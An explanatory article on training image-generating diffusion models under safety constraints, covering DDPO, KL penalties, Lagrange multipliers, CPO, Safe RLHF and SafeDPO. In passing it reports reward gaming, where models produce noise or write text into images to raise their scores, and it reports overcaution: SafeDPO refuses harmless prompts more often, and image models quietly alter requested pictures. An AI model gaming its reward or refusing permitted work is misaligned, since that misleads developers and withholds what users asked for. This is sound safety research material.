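# Safety constraints in the training of image-generating diffusion models

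## How image generators are trained and what a safety constraint adds

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Imagen, which turn a written prompt into a picture, all work this way. Developers train these models to match very large collections of captioned images from the web, without taking harm into account. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* that the models can produce explicit or violent pictures as a result, sometimes when the prompt did not ask for any.

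Constrained training is one way to reduce harmful output from an image generator. Developers take a pretrained generator, called the reference model, and train it further to keep a measure of harm below a stated limit while preserving as much as possible of what the model already did well. This measure, the safety cost, scores each image, with higher numbers for more harmful images. Some researchers would limit the average cost over many images, others want the limit to hold for every image, and others would teach safety through preferences and rewards without an explicit limit. This disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how a diffusion model produces an image and at which points training can change the result.

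### From noise to image

Training begins by ruining good images. Call a clean image $x_0$. The forward process adds a little Gaussian (bell-curve) noise at each of $T$ steps:

$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\big(\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\big)$$

Here $\beta_t$ is a small number, fixed in advance, that sets how much noise step $t$ adds. Each step shrinks the picture slightly and mixes in noise, so that after the last step almost nothing of the picture remains. Since sums of Gaussians are again Gaussian, one formula leads straight from the clean image to any step:

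$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I), \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s)$$

Generation has to reverse this process. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel trained a neural network $\epsilon_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, to predict the noise $\epsilon$ in a noisy image $x_t$ at step $t$. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, $\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$, averaged over random images, steps and noise. This loss is a reweighted form of a bound on the likelihood of the training data. According to Alexander Nichol and Prafulla Dhariwal, in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021), Ho's group got much better images from the reweighted loss than from the bound. So a diffusion model never has an exact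 likelihood for a finished image, only a bound on it, which causes problems later.

With the noise predictor in hand, each step of the reverse process is a draw from a Gaussian. Writing $y$ for the text prompt,

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, y) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,y,t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big), \qquad \mu_\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\Big(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y,t)\Big)$$

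The network determines the mean, and the variance $\sigma_t^2$ is fixed for each step. To make a picture, the sampler draws pure noise $x_T$ and takes reverse steps until it reaches $x_0$. Black, Janner and colleagues used 50 steps in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Because every step is a random draw, the same prompt gives a different picture each time.

The prompt enters through a text encoder, which converts the words into vectors, and through cross-attention layers inside the denoising network. In these layers, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains, the image features act as queries and the text vectors as keys and values, so each region of the picture can draw on the words relevant to it. Samplers then exaggerate the effect of the prompt, a technique known as classifier-free guidance. The network predicts the noise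 once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler combines the two:

$$\tilde\epsilon = w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y,t) + (1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

A guidance weight of $w=1$ gives the plain prediction with the prompt; Black and colleagues used $w=5$. When they fine-tuned only the prediction with the prompt, the images got rapidly worse after the first round. They hypothesized that the old guidance weight no longer suited the changed network. Training the combined prediction fixed the problem. A safety limit therefore has to hold for the guided model, because people see that model's images.

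Most of this takes place in a compressed space. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, noted that training a strong diffusion model directly on pixels often takes hundreds of GPU days. They first ran images through an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a picture into a smaller array, called a latent, and a decoder restores the picture. They then did the diffusion on the latent. In latent models $x_t$ is therefore a noisy latent, and the decoder turns the final $x_0$ into a picture. An ordinary image classifier cannot judge the intermediate stages. Black and colleagues point out that classifiers used to steer generation midway would have to be retrained on noisy images. It is therefore more natural to score a picture, for beauty or for harm, after it is finished.

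### Denoising as a series of decisions

When finished images can be scored, the developer tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(x_0,y)]$ over prompts $y$ and images $x_0$. The score $r$ may come from a reward model, a network that rates how good an image is for a given prompt. The usual example in this literature is ImageReward, which was trained on human assessments.

One simple approach is to sample many pictures, give more weight to those that score highly, and run the ordinary denoising training on them. This treats generating the whole picture as a single decision. The theory behind the weighting requires the exact likelihood of the finished picture, which a diffusion model does not provide. Black and colleagues conclude that the method raises the expected reward only "very approximately".

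In 2023 two groups, working independently, found the same way around this. Black's group named its method DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization). Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, presented the other. Both treat every denoising step as a decision of its own, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning:

- The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, $(y, t, x_t)$.
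- The action is the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$.
- The policy, the rule that chooses each action, is the model's own distribution $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y)$.
- The next state follows from the action with no further randomness.
- The reward is zero at every step until the picture is finished, and then it is $r(x_0,y)$.

Each denoising step is a draw from a Gaussian with known mean and variance, so its likelihood is easy to compute exactly. The method uses these likelihoods instead of the probability of the finished picture, which has no closed form because it sums over every path that could have led to it.

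The gradient follows in a few lines. The probability of a whole denoising path is a product,

$$p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid y) = p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y)$$

and the expected reward is the integral of $r$ against it. Take the gradient inside the integral (Fan and colleagues state the continuity conditions that permit this) and use the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the term for the starting noise drops out because it does not depend on $\theta$:

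$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x_0,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y)\Big]$$

For a Gaussian step, each term of the sum equals $(\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta)^{\top}(x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta)/\sigma_t^2$. At each step, the random draw $x_{t-1}$ lands slightly away from the predicted mean $\mu_\theta$. The update moves the mean towards the draw if the finished picture scored above average, and away from it if the picture scored below average. The update uses only the reward's value, so the reward doesn't have to be differentiable. It can be a file size or the yes-or-no output of a harm classifier.

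The resulting gradient is noisy because one score at the end has to account for 50 decisions. Lamba and colleagues describe this as a problem of credit assignment, since one cannot tell from the score whether an early or a late step was at fault. To reduce the noise, Black and colleagues normalise the rewards separately for each prompt. For multi-prompt training, Fan and colleagues add a second network that predicts the final reward from a half-denoised image, and they subtract its prediction. For the prompt "A dog on the moon", this raised the ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51. Both groups also reuse each batch of samples for several updates. They correct for changes in the model since the batch was sampled, and clip the correction factor when it differs from 1 by more than 0.0001.

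The method improves the scores it targets. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DDPO clearly beat the weighting approach at making images that were easy to compress, hard to compress, or rated highly by an aesthetic scorer. Fan and colleagues trained on 104 prompts from a standard captioning dataset and raised the average ImageReward score from 0.22 to 0.55, while the aesthetic score barely moved (5.39 to 5.43). The formulation is still in use. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) describes two newer methods, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, as combining the DDPO decision process with GRPO, which compares each output with others made from the same prompt.

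### Why training stays near the reference model

A generator can raise its score without making better pictures. When Black and colleagues rewarded images for being hard to compress, the generator ended up producing plain high-frequency noise. When they asked for a given number of animals and had a vision-language model (a network that describes pictures in words) check the result, the generator learned to write the number into the picture instead. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". A subtler side effect appeared in their experiments on matching the prompt, where nearly all pictures became more cartoon-like, although the reward had no term for cartoon style.

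A safety cost is open to the same failure. A blank canvas is perfectly harmless, and so is a picture that happens to confuse the harm classifier. Fan and colleagues therefore penalise distance from the reference model, and they measure distance by the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\Big]$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as $p$ moves away from $q$. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A divergence of one nat means a typical sample from the new model is about 2.7 times as probable under the new model as under the old one.

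What one would like to penalise is the divergence between finished pictures, but that again involves the unknown probability of a finished picture. Fan and colleagues prove that a computable quantity lies above it:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid y)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0\mid y)\big) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y)\big)\Big]$$

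The right-hand side is the path-wise KL, the divergence between the two models' whole denoising sequences. For two Gaussians with the same variance, each term is $\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$, so computing it only requires running both networks on the same noisy image and comparing their outputs. A small path-wise KL guarantees similar pictures, but a large one does not imply different pictures, because two models can reach the same pictures through different denoising sequences.

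Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty is necessary. Fan and colleagues trained with and without it on the prompt "A green colored rabbit". The model trained without it sometimes drew over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes, while the model trained with it scored well on both ImageReward and aesthetics. Black and colleagues then trained without the penalty on the same four test prompts used for DPOK and reported higher scores than DPOK's published ones. Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) also omit the penalty in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*. They cite Black's result, along with theoretical work suggesting that a model trained on its own fresh samples stays close to its starting point even without the penalty.

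The evidence on both sides is thin. Fan's comparison covers one prompt, with 50 images per model. Black's run showed significant over-optimisation within 25,000 reward queries on one of the four prompts, "four wolves in the park", and for their main experiments the group chose by hand the last checkpoint before each model began to deteriorate. Stopping early also limits how far a model moves from its starting point, so their results do not show that this distance can be ignored. In constrained training, closeness to the reference model also provides a standard for judging whether training has met the requirement to "preserve everything else".

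### From a reward to a limit

Everything so far has a single score to raise. A constrained decision problem adds a second score that has to stay under a threshold. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the general form: besides the reward there are one or more cost functions, each with its own limit, and the task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected costs respect the limits. For an image generator with one safety cost $C$, assigned to the finished picture, it reads

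$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x_0,y)\big]\le d$$

often with a KL penalty towards the reference model added to the reward. This is an average constraint. If $C$ is 1 for a harmful picture and 0 for any other, the expected cost is simply the share of harmful pictures, and $d=0.01$ permits one in a hundred over the mix of prompts used in training. A per-image constraint would instead demand $C(x_0,y)\le d$ of every picture. The cost itself usually comes from a cost model, a network trained to predict the safety cost, so what training limits is predicted harm.

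A constraint differs from two more familiar tools, the filter and the fixed penalty. Suppose 6 out of 100 pictures that the reference model generates for the request "a summer evening at the beach" contain nudity, and the developer will accept at most 1.

A filter uses a classifier to check each finished picture and withhold those it labels unacceptable, without changing the generator. The model still makes the six pictures. The user sees a blank in place of each one the classifier flags, but still sees any it misses.

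With a fixed penalty, the developer chooses the weight $\lambda$, say 5, and then retrains the model on $r-\lambda C$. The retrained model might produce 3 nude pictures in 100, or it might produce none because it now draws beaches without people. Training doesn't adjust the weight in either case, so the developer measures the result, picks another weight and trains again.

With a constraint, the developer sets the limit at 1 in 100 and the training procedure determines the weight. Once the model meets the limit, training no longer pushes it to remove people from beach scenes and can go on improving the pictures. The remaining 1 in 100 still gets through, but the developer can add a filter after the trained model to catch it.

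The choice of a fixed penalty weight can matter a great deal, depending on the problem. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone. With a weight of 1, the robot pursued the reward and violated the safety limit heavily. With a weight of 5, it kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward. This shows that usable weights can lie in a narrow range that isn't known beforehand, though one robot task can't establish how sensitive an image generator would be to the weight.

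### Adjusting the weight during training

The usual way to find the weight is a Lagrange multiplier. Training works on

$$L(\theta,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-d\big), \qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

and alternates between two moves. The model takes a step that raises $L$. The multiplier then moves in proportion to the violation:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\big)$$

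where $\hat J_C$ is the average cost in the latest batch of pictures and $\eta$ is a learning rate. Take the beach example with $\eta=20$ and a multiplier that starts at zero. A batch with a harm rate of 0.06 raises it to 1.0. If the next batch comes in at 0.03, it rises again, to 1.4. A batch at 0.005 is under the limit and brings it down to 1.3. If the model never violates the limit, the multiplier stays at zero and training is ordinary reward maximisation.

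Since $\lambda d$ does not depend on the model's parameters, the update for the model is the policy gradient derived above with $r-\lambda C$ in place of $r$. A team with working DDPO code therefore only needs to add a cost score and one number. Safe RLHF, a constrained method for language models, works this way, and so does the dual training of diffusion models. Once the multiplier settles, a fixed penalty with the same weight would favour the same model, but the constrained method finds that weight without anyone having to guess it and adjusts it if the prompts change or someone rescales the reward.

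The drawback is that the multiplier reacts only after a violation has happened. In the robot experiments, Achiam and colleagues saw the constrained quantity rise sharply under such a scheme at around iteration 350, when the four-legged robot learned to run and the multiplier could not increase fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler agent within the limit but could substantially reduce its reward. In general, only the final policy is sure to satisfy the constraint, provided that training converges.

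### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay within the limit, at least approximately. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), computes a new multiplier at each update instead of carrying one over from the previous update.

It first replaces the true reward and cost of a candidate policy, which would require new samples to measure, with surrogates that use samples from the current policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a recent extension of the algorithm, notes that the reward surrogate agrees with the true objective in both value and gradient at the current policy. That makes it trustworthy nearby and unreliable far away, so CPO restricts each update to a trust region, a neighbourhood in which the average KL divergence from the current policy stays below a small number $\delta$. Inside that region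 it treats reward and cost as straight lines and the KL divergence as a quadratic. For a change of parameters $\Delta$ the update solves

$$\max_\Delta\ g^\top\Delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \big(J_C-d\big)+b^\top\Delta\le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta\le\delta$$

where $J_C$ is the current expected cost, $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, and $H$ is the curvature of the KL divergence. Geometrically, the trust region is an ellipsoid, the cost limit slices it with a flat plane, and the algorithm looks for the point of highest reward on the permitted side. With a single constraint there is an explicit formula for the answer. CPO then shortens the step, if necessary, until the sampled estimates satisfy the limits. If an earlier error has left the whole ellipsoid on the wrong side of the plane, it forgets about reward for one update and only brings the cost down.

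Unlike DPOK's KL penalty, the trust region measures distance from the latest version of the policy. Its centre moves with every update, so many small steps can still carry a model far from the reference model.

For the update with exact surrogates, Achiam and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on the expected cost of the next policy:

$$J_C \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

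Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later costs less weight, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest extra cost, in any state, of the new policy's choices, measured under the old policy. A smaller trust region gives a tighter bound, but the denominator loosens it, multiplying the violation term by 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$. A denoising chain normally has no discounting, so the formula as it stands gives no bound for an image generator. That would require a version for a fixed number of steps.

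In practice the algorithm did better than the bound. It held the cost almost exactly at the limit on the simpler robot tasks and came close on the others. But these policy networks had only two hidden layers (64 and 32 units), and the method is harder to apply to larger ones. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) lists its sources of error: the samples, the straight-line and quadratic approximations, and the need to invert $H$, a matrix with as many rows as the policy has parameters. Even with only thousands of parameters, Achiam's group used an iterative method to avoid computing the inverse explicitly. An image generator can have hundreds of millions, although fine-tuning a small set of added weights, as Fan and colleagues did, leaves far fewer to train.

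An image developer also has less need for CPO, which aims to keep a model within its safety limit throughout training. A robot arm that breaks its limit during training can injure someone, whereas an image generator that does so produces unsafe images on the developer's own machines. As long as nobody releases that checkpoint, only the final model has to comply, and a Lagrange multiplier can achieve this with much less computation.

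## Constrained training in language models and what changes for images

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) showed that constrained training can work on a chatbot. It built on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to score higher on the reward model. *Safe RLHF* added a limit on average harm and enforced it with a Lagrange multiplier. Much of this method would work on an image generator with little change. Methods are harder to transfer when they need the probability of a finished output or rely on the model being able to refuse.

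### Safe RLHF step by step

When annotators pick the better of two answers, they have to judge helpfulness and harm together. For the question "How to become a serial killer", one answer is complete and well organised, and the other declines and mentions the legal risks. An annotator choosing between them must decide on the spot how to weigh the first answer's greater helpfulness against the second's greater safety.

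Dai and colleagues instead collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators first marked each answer safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt once on each criterion. Agreement between annotators was 69% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

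The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. Write $y$ for the prompt, as before, and $a$ for an answer. The model assumes that people prefer $a$ to $a'$ with probability

$$P(a\succ a') = \sigma\big(r(a,y)-r(a',y)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between two rewards counts, so adding 10 to all of them changes nothing. A limit on harm, however, needs a fixed zero. The cost model therefore learns from the safety labels as well as the rankings. For a pair in which $a$ is the more harmful answer, its loss is

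$$-\log\sigma\big(C(a,y)-C(a',y)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s\,C(a,y)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s'\,C(a',y)\big)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are $+1$ for an answer labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled harmless. The first term puts the pair in the right order. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. Over three rounds of training, the cost models put 85–96% of test answers on the correct side of zero and ranked 74–76% of pairs correctly. When the group used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less. That is a warning for image developers, who may be tempted to use a ready-made classifier.

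The group first wrote the constraint as $C(a,y)\le 0$ for every answer the model might write. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two.

Training used proximal policy optimization (PPO). A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and PPO removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set fraction (here 10%) per batch. Each update raises the combined score $(r-\lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$. The denominator keeps the updates from growing with the multiplier, and a penalty on drift from the reference model has the same weight whatever $\lambda$ is. The multiplier then moves on a logarithmic scale:

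$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,\big(\hat J_C-d\big)$$

Here $\hat J_C$ is a running average of the cost, $d$ is the limit and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive, but a small multiplier recovers slowly. With $\alpha=0.01$, as in the first round, an average cost 2 above the limit raises a multiplier of 1 by about 2%, but a multiplier of 0.1 by only 0.2%.

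The group ran this cycle three times on Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers, and added those prompts to the training set. Each round used the previous round's model as its reference, so only some continued training on Alpaca's original instruction data kept the final model close to the first one.

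On the group's test prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also rated the final model more helpful, by 364 points on the Elo scale. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and a model with a lead of that size usually wins about 89% of them.

The group also trained with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 and below, or 5 and above, over-optimized one aim at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged their gains to be smaller than Safe RLHF's. This is weaker evidence for the multiplier than it looks, because a finer search around 1 and 2 might have found a fixed weight that works as well.

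### Safety training from preference pairs

Later papers changed different parts of this method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for giving no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and aims to provide one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, while *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the multiplier and extends the method to multimodal feedback. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost during generation.

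The largest simplification removes reinforcement learning altogether. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on a formula for the best policy when the objective is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$\pi^*(a\mid y)=\frac{1}{Z(y)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid y)\,e^{r(a,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(y)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z(y)$, and in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt the unknown $Z(y)$ cancels. The language model's own probabilities can therefore take the place of the reward model. For a preferred answer $a^+$ and a rejected answer $a^-$, the loss is

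$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+\mid y)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^-\mid y)}\right)$$

An early safety version, *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), still needed a reward model and a cost model to build a new set of preferences for each value of the multiplier. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, dispensed with both. They went back to the constraint on every single answer and set the reward of an unsafe answer to minus infinity. In the formula above, each unsafe answer then has probability zero. They show that a simple edit of the data has the same effect:

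- If the preferred answer is safe, keep the pair.
- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, drop the pair.

An optional margin pushes safe and unsafe answers further apart during training without changing the ideal solution.

Five human annotators found SafeDPO about as safe as Safe RLHF (0.943 against 0.932) and about as helpful (0.499 against 0.497). The model both started from scored 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness, so both methods made it much less helpful. The two methods differ on XSTest, a set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. Some of the harmless prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game.

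| Training method | Harmless prompts refused, fully or partly | Harmful prompts answered harmlessly |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness alone | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO without pairs whose preferred answer is unsafe | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Deleting the bad pairs did little, so the model apparently has to learn from examples in which a safe answer is preferred to an unsafe one. The 100% figure comes from a test on 200 prompts. On a larger test set, a cost model rated about 3% of SafeDPO's answers unsafe. The zero probability holds for the ideal solution of the equations, which a trained network only approximates.

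Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, placed SafeDPO in a wider family of methods. They subtract a finite penalty $K$ from the reward of an unsafe answer and ask how much more probable one answer should be than another under the ideal model:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a^+\mid y)}{\pi^*(a^-\mid y)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+\mid y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^-\mid y)}\left(\frac{P(a^+\succ a^-)}{P(a^-\succ a^+)}\right)^{1/\beta}e^{-K(u^+-u^-)/\beta}$$

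where $u$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. The ideal ratio is the reference model's ratio, corrected once for what people find helpful and once for safety. Training then makes the model's ratio match it, a task known as density-ratio matching. Different measures of the mismatch give different losses, and one of them is exactly SafeDPO's, margin included. Nguyen's group preferred a loss that gives more weight to pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer.

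On models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, BSO scored higher than Safe RLHF and SafeDPO on both helpfulness and safety. The penalty had to be tuned, since $K=30$ worked best on the smaller model and safety fell again at 40 and above. The tests covered only these small models and a single dataset with yes-or-no safety labels. The approach is still changing, and *Suan* (2026), which appeared in September, aims to correct direct preference training for safety.

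### The probability of a finished output

A language model can supply the probabilities that these losses need. It writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product of probabilities that the model computes anyway:

$$\pi(a\mid y)=\prod_{i}\pi(a_i\mid y,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

A diffusion model can do the same for a denoising path but has only a bound for the finished picture.

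Safe RLHF needs only path probabilities because it trains with PPO, which uses just the probability of each decision. In a language model, each decision is the choice of a token, and in an image generator it is a denoising step.

SafeDPO and BSO are harder to transfer. For each pair, they need the probability of both finished outputs under both the trained model and the reference model. Lower bounds on the log-probabilities are risky substitutes because their gaps from the true values are unknown. The loss adds some of these bounds and subtracts others, so the total can be too high or too low. Using path probabilities instead would reward or punish the denoising path as well as the picture. *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training* (2024) states its problem in terms of KL divergences, then rewrites it, including the constraint, using the evidence lower bound (ELBO), the bound on likelihood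 behind diffusion training.

### Measuring closeness to the reference model

The same gap affects the measure of how far training has moved a model. Leaving out the prompt, the chain rule for KL divergence splits the path-wise KL between a new model $p$ and a reference model $q$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_{0:T})\,\|\,q(x_{0:T})\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_0)\,\|\,q(x_0)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\|\,q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big)\Big]$$

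The first part is the KL between the two models' final images, and the second measures how differently the models reach the same image. The second part is never negative, so the path-wise KL is never smaller than the KL between final images, which is Fan and colleagues' inequality. The gap between the two KLs is exactly the second part.

The path-wise KL can be much larger than the KL between the final images. In a toy example where each image is a single number, the reference model draws $x_1$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and then draws $x_0$ from one with mean $x_1$, both with variance 1. A second model uses the same variances but means of 3 for $x_1$ and $x_1-3$ for $x_0$. Both models produce the same distribution of $x_0$, so the KL between their final images is zero. But the means differ by 3 at each of the two steps, which adds $3^2/2=4.5$ nats per step, so the path-wise KL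 is 9 nats.

For an ordinary chatbot, the two measures are the same because the sequence of tokens is the answer. They differ if a chatbot writes hidden reasoning first and only the final answer matters.

The distinction matters most when the objective is to stay close to the pretrained model. In *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025) minimize the KL divergence from the pretrained model while requiring average rewards to reach stated levels. If one of the rewards is a safety score, this directly expresses the goal of making the model safe and preserving everything else. They say that closeness between the final distributions is the main concern when combining several models, but they use the path-wise KL for alignment. Their formula for the final-image KL requires each network to describe the exact removal of noise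 from some distribution of images, and a network might not do this during fine-tuning.

This substitution would make no difference if the new model could have any distribution over paths. The best solution would then keep the reference model's paths to each picture and change only how often each picture appears, so the excess would be zero. A real sampler always starts from the same noise distribution and takes Gaussian steps of a fixed width, so it generally cannot match this solution exactly. Training may therefore result in a model whose denoising steps are closer to the reference model's, even when another model's pictures would be closer.

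The path-wise KL also depends on the sampler. Each of its terms has $\sigma_t^2$ in the denominator, so halving $\sigma_t$ quadruples the contribution of the same difference between predicted means. If the sampler adds no noise, any difference makes the KL infinite. A KL of five nats can therefore correspond to quite different amounts of change in the images under different samplers.

### A safe output for a forbidden prompt

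SafeDPO's proof assumes that the reference model gives a safe answer to every prompt with at least some fixed probability $\delta$. Kim and colleagues consider this mild because the model can always refuse. The assumption is reasonable for text, since even Alpaca-7B, before any safety training, answered almost half of Dai's test prompts harmlessly.

An image generator on its own has to return an image. Lamba and colleagues write that a safely aligned diffusion model should "refuse or alter" forbidden prompts, which leaves open what a refusal would look like. If someone asks for a nude portrait of a named actor, the developer could accept a blank canvas, a portrait of the actor fully dressed, a nude of nobody in particular or a landscape. The cost model has to identify which of these are safe, and the reward model has to rank them.

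The KL penalty already favours some of these outputs. If the reference model draws a safe picture for a prompt with probability $\delta$, the closest model that is always safe draws only those safe pictures, in the same relative proportions. Its KL divergence from the reference model is $\ln(1/\delta)$ nats. This is 0.06 nats in the beach example, where 94 of 100 pictures were acceptable, and 6.9 nats for an explicit prompt that yields one safe picture in a thousand. For the explicit prompt, the safe pictures are cases where the reference model failed to follow the prompt, such as by drawing a dressed figure or a cropped face. A model that always drew a blank canvas would be much further from the reference model, which practically never draws one.

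A model trained under constraints will therefore tend to answer a forbidden request with an altered version of the picture, unless the developer trains it to produce a refusal image. A reward for matching the prompt strengthens this tendency, since it favours the picture that best matches the prompt among those the cost model rates as acceptable. Some of these pictures will be close to the limit of what is allowed, where the cost model's errors matter most.

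Overcaution is also harder to notice when a model alters a picture instead of refusing the request. A chatbot turns down a harmless question in words, so researchers can count the refusals with XSTest. If an image generator puts a swimming costume on a classical statue, nothing in the picture shows that safety training caused it, and someone has to compare the picture with the request to spot the change.

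### Judging an unfinished output

A reader can often tell from half an answer about building a weapon where the rest is going. An early noisy image shows almost nothing. The denoising network does offer a preview, because one can subtract the predicted noise and rescale:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This multiplies any error in the predicted noise by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. The factor is 1 when picture and noise are equally strong ($\bar\alpha_t=0.5$). Near the start of generation, at $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$, it is about 10, and the preview is mostly guesswork, though it improves as the noise is removed. The network that Fan and colleagues added to DPOK predicted the final reward from half-denoised images well enough to help training, so an unfinished picture carries some usable information.

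This contrast with text affects training less than one would expect. Dai and colleagues assign the whole cost to the last token, just as DDPO scores only the finished picture. Dai and colleagues' sequences run to as many as 512 tokens, while Black and colleagues used 50 denoising steps for DDPO, so the chatbot has the harder credit assignment problem if judged by the number of decisions behind each score. Being able to read partial text helps a filter more than it helps training, because a filter can stop a harmful answer halfway.

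### Models that cross the line between text and images

Some language models, like image diffusion models, have likelihoods that are hard to compute. A masked-diffusion language model starts from a text in which every token is hidden and fills in the tokens in parallel. LLaDA is a large model of this kind that was trained from scratch. According to Lamba and colleagues, these models often provide only an ELBO or a random estimate of a text's probability. Before LLaDA 1.5 could be trained on preferences, its developers therefore had to reduce the noise in those estimates. They did this by choosing how to allocate their random samples and by pairing the samples so that errors partly cancelled. An image developer who wants to use SafeDPO with a bound faces a similar problem, but an image model can't refuse a request in words, as LLaDA can.

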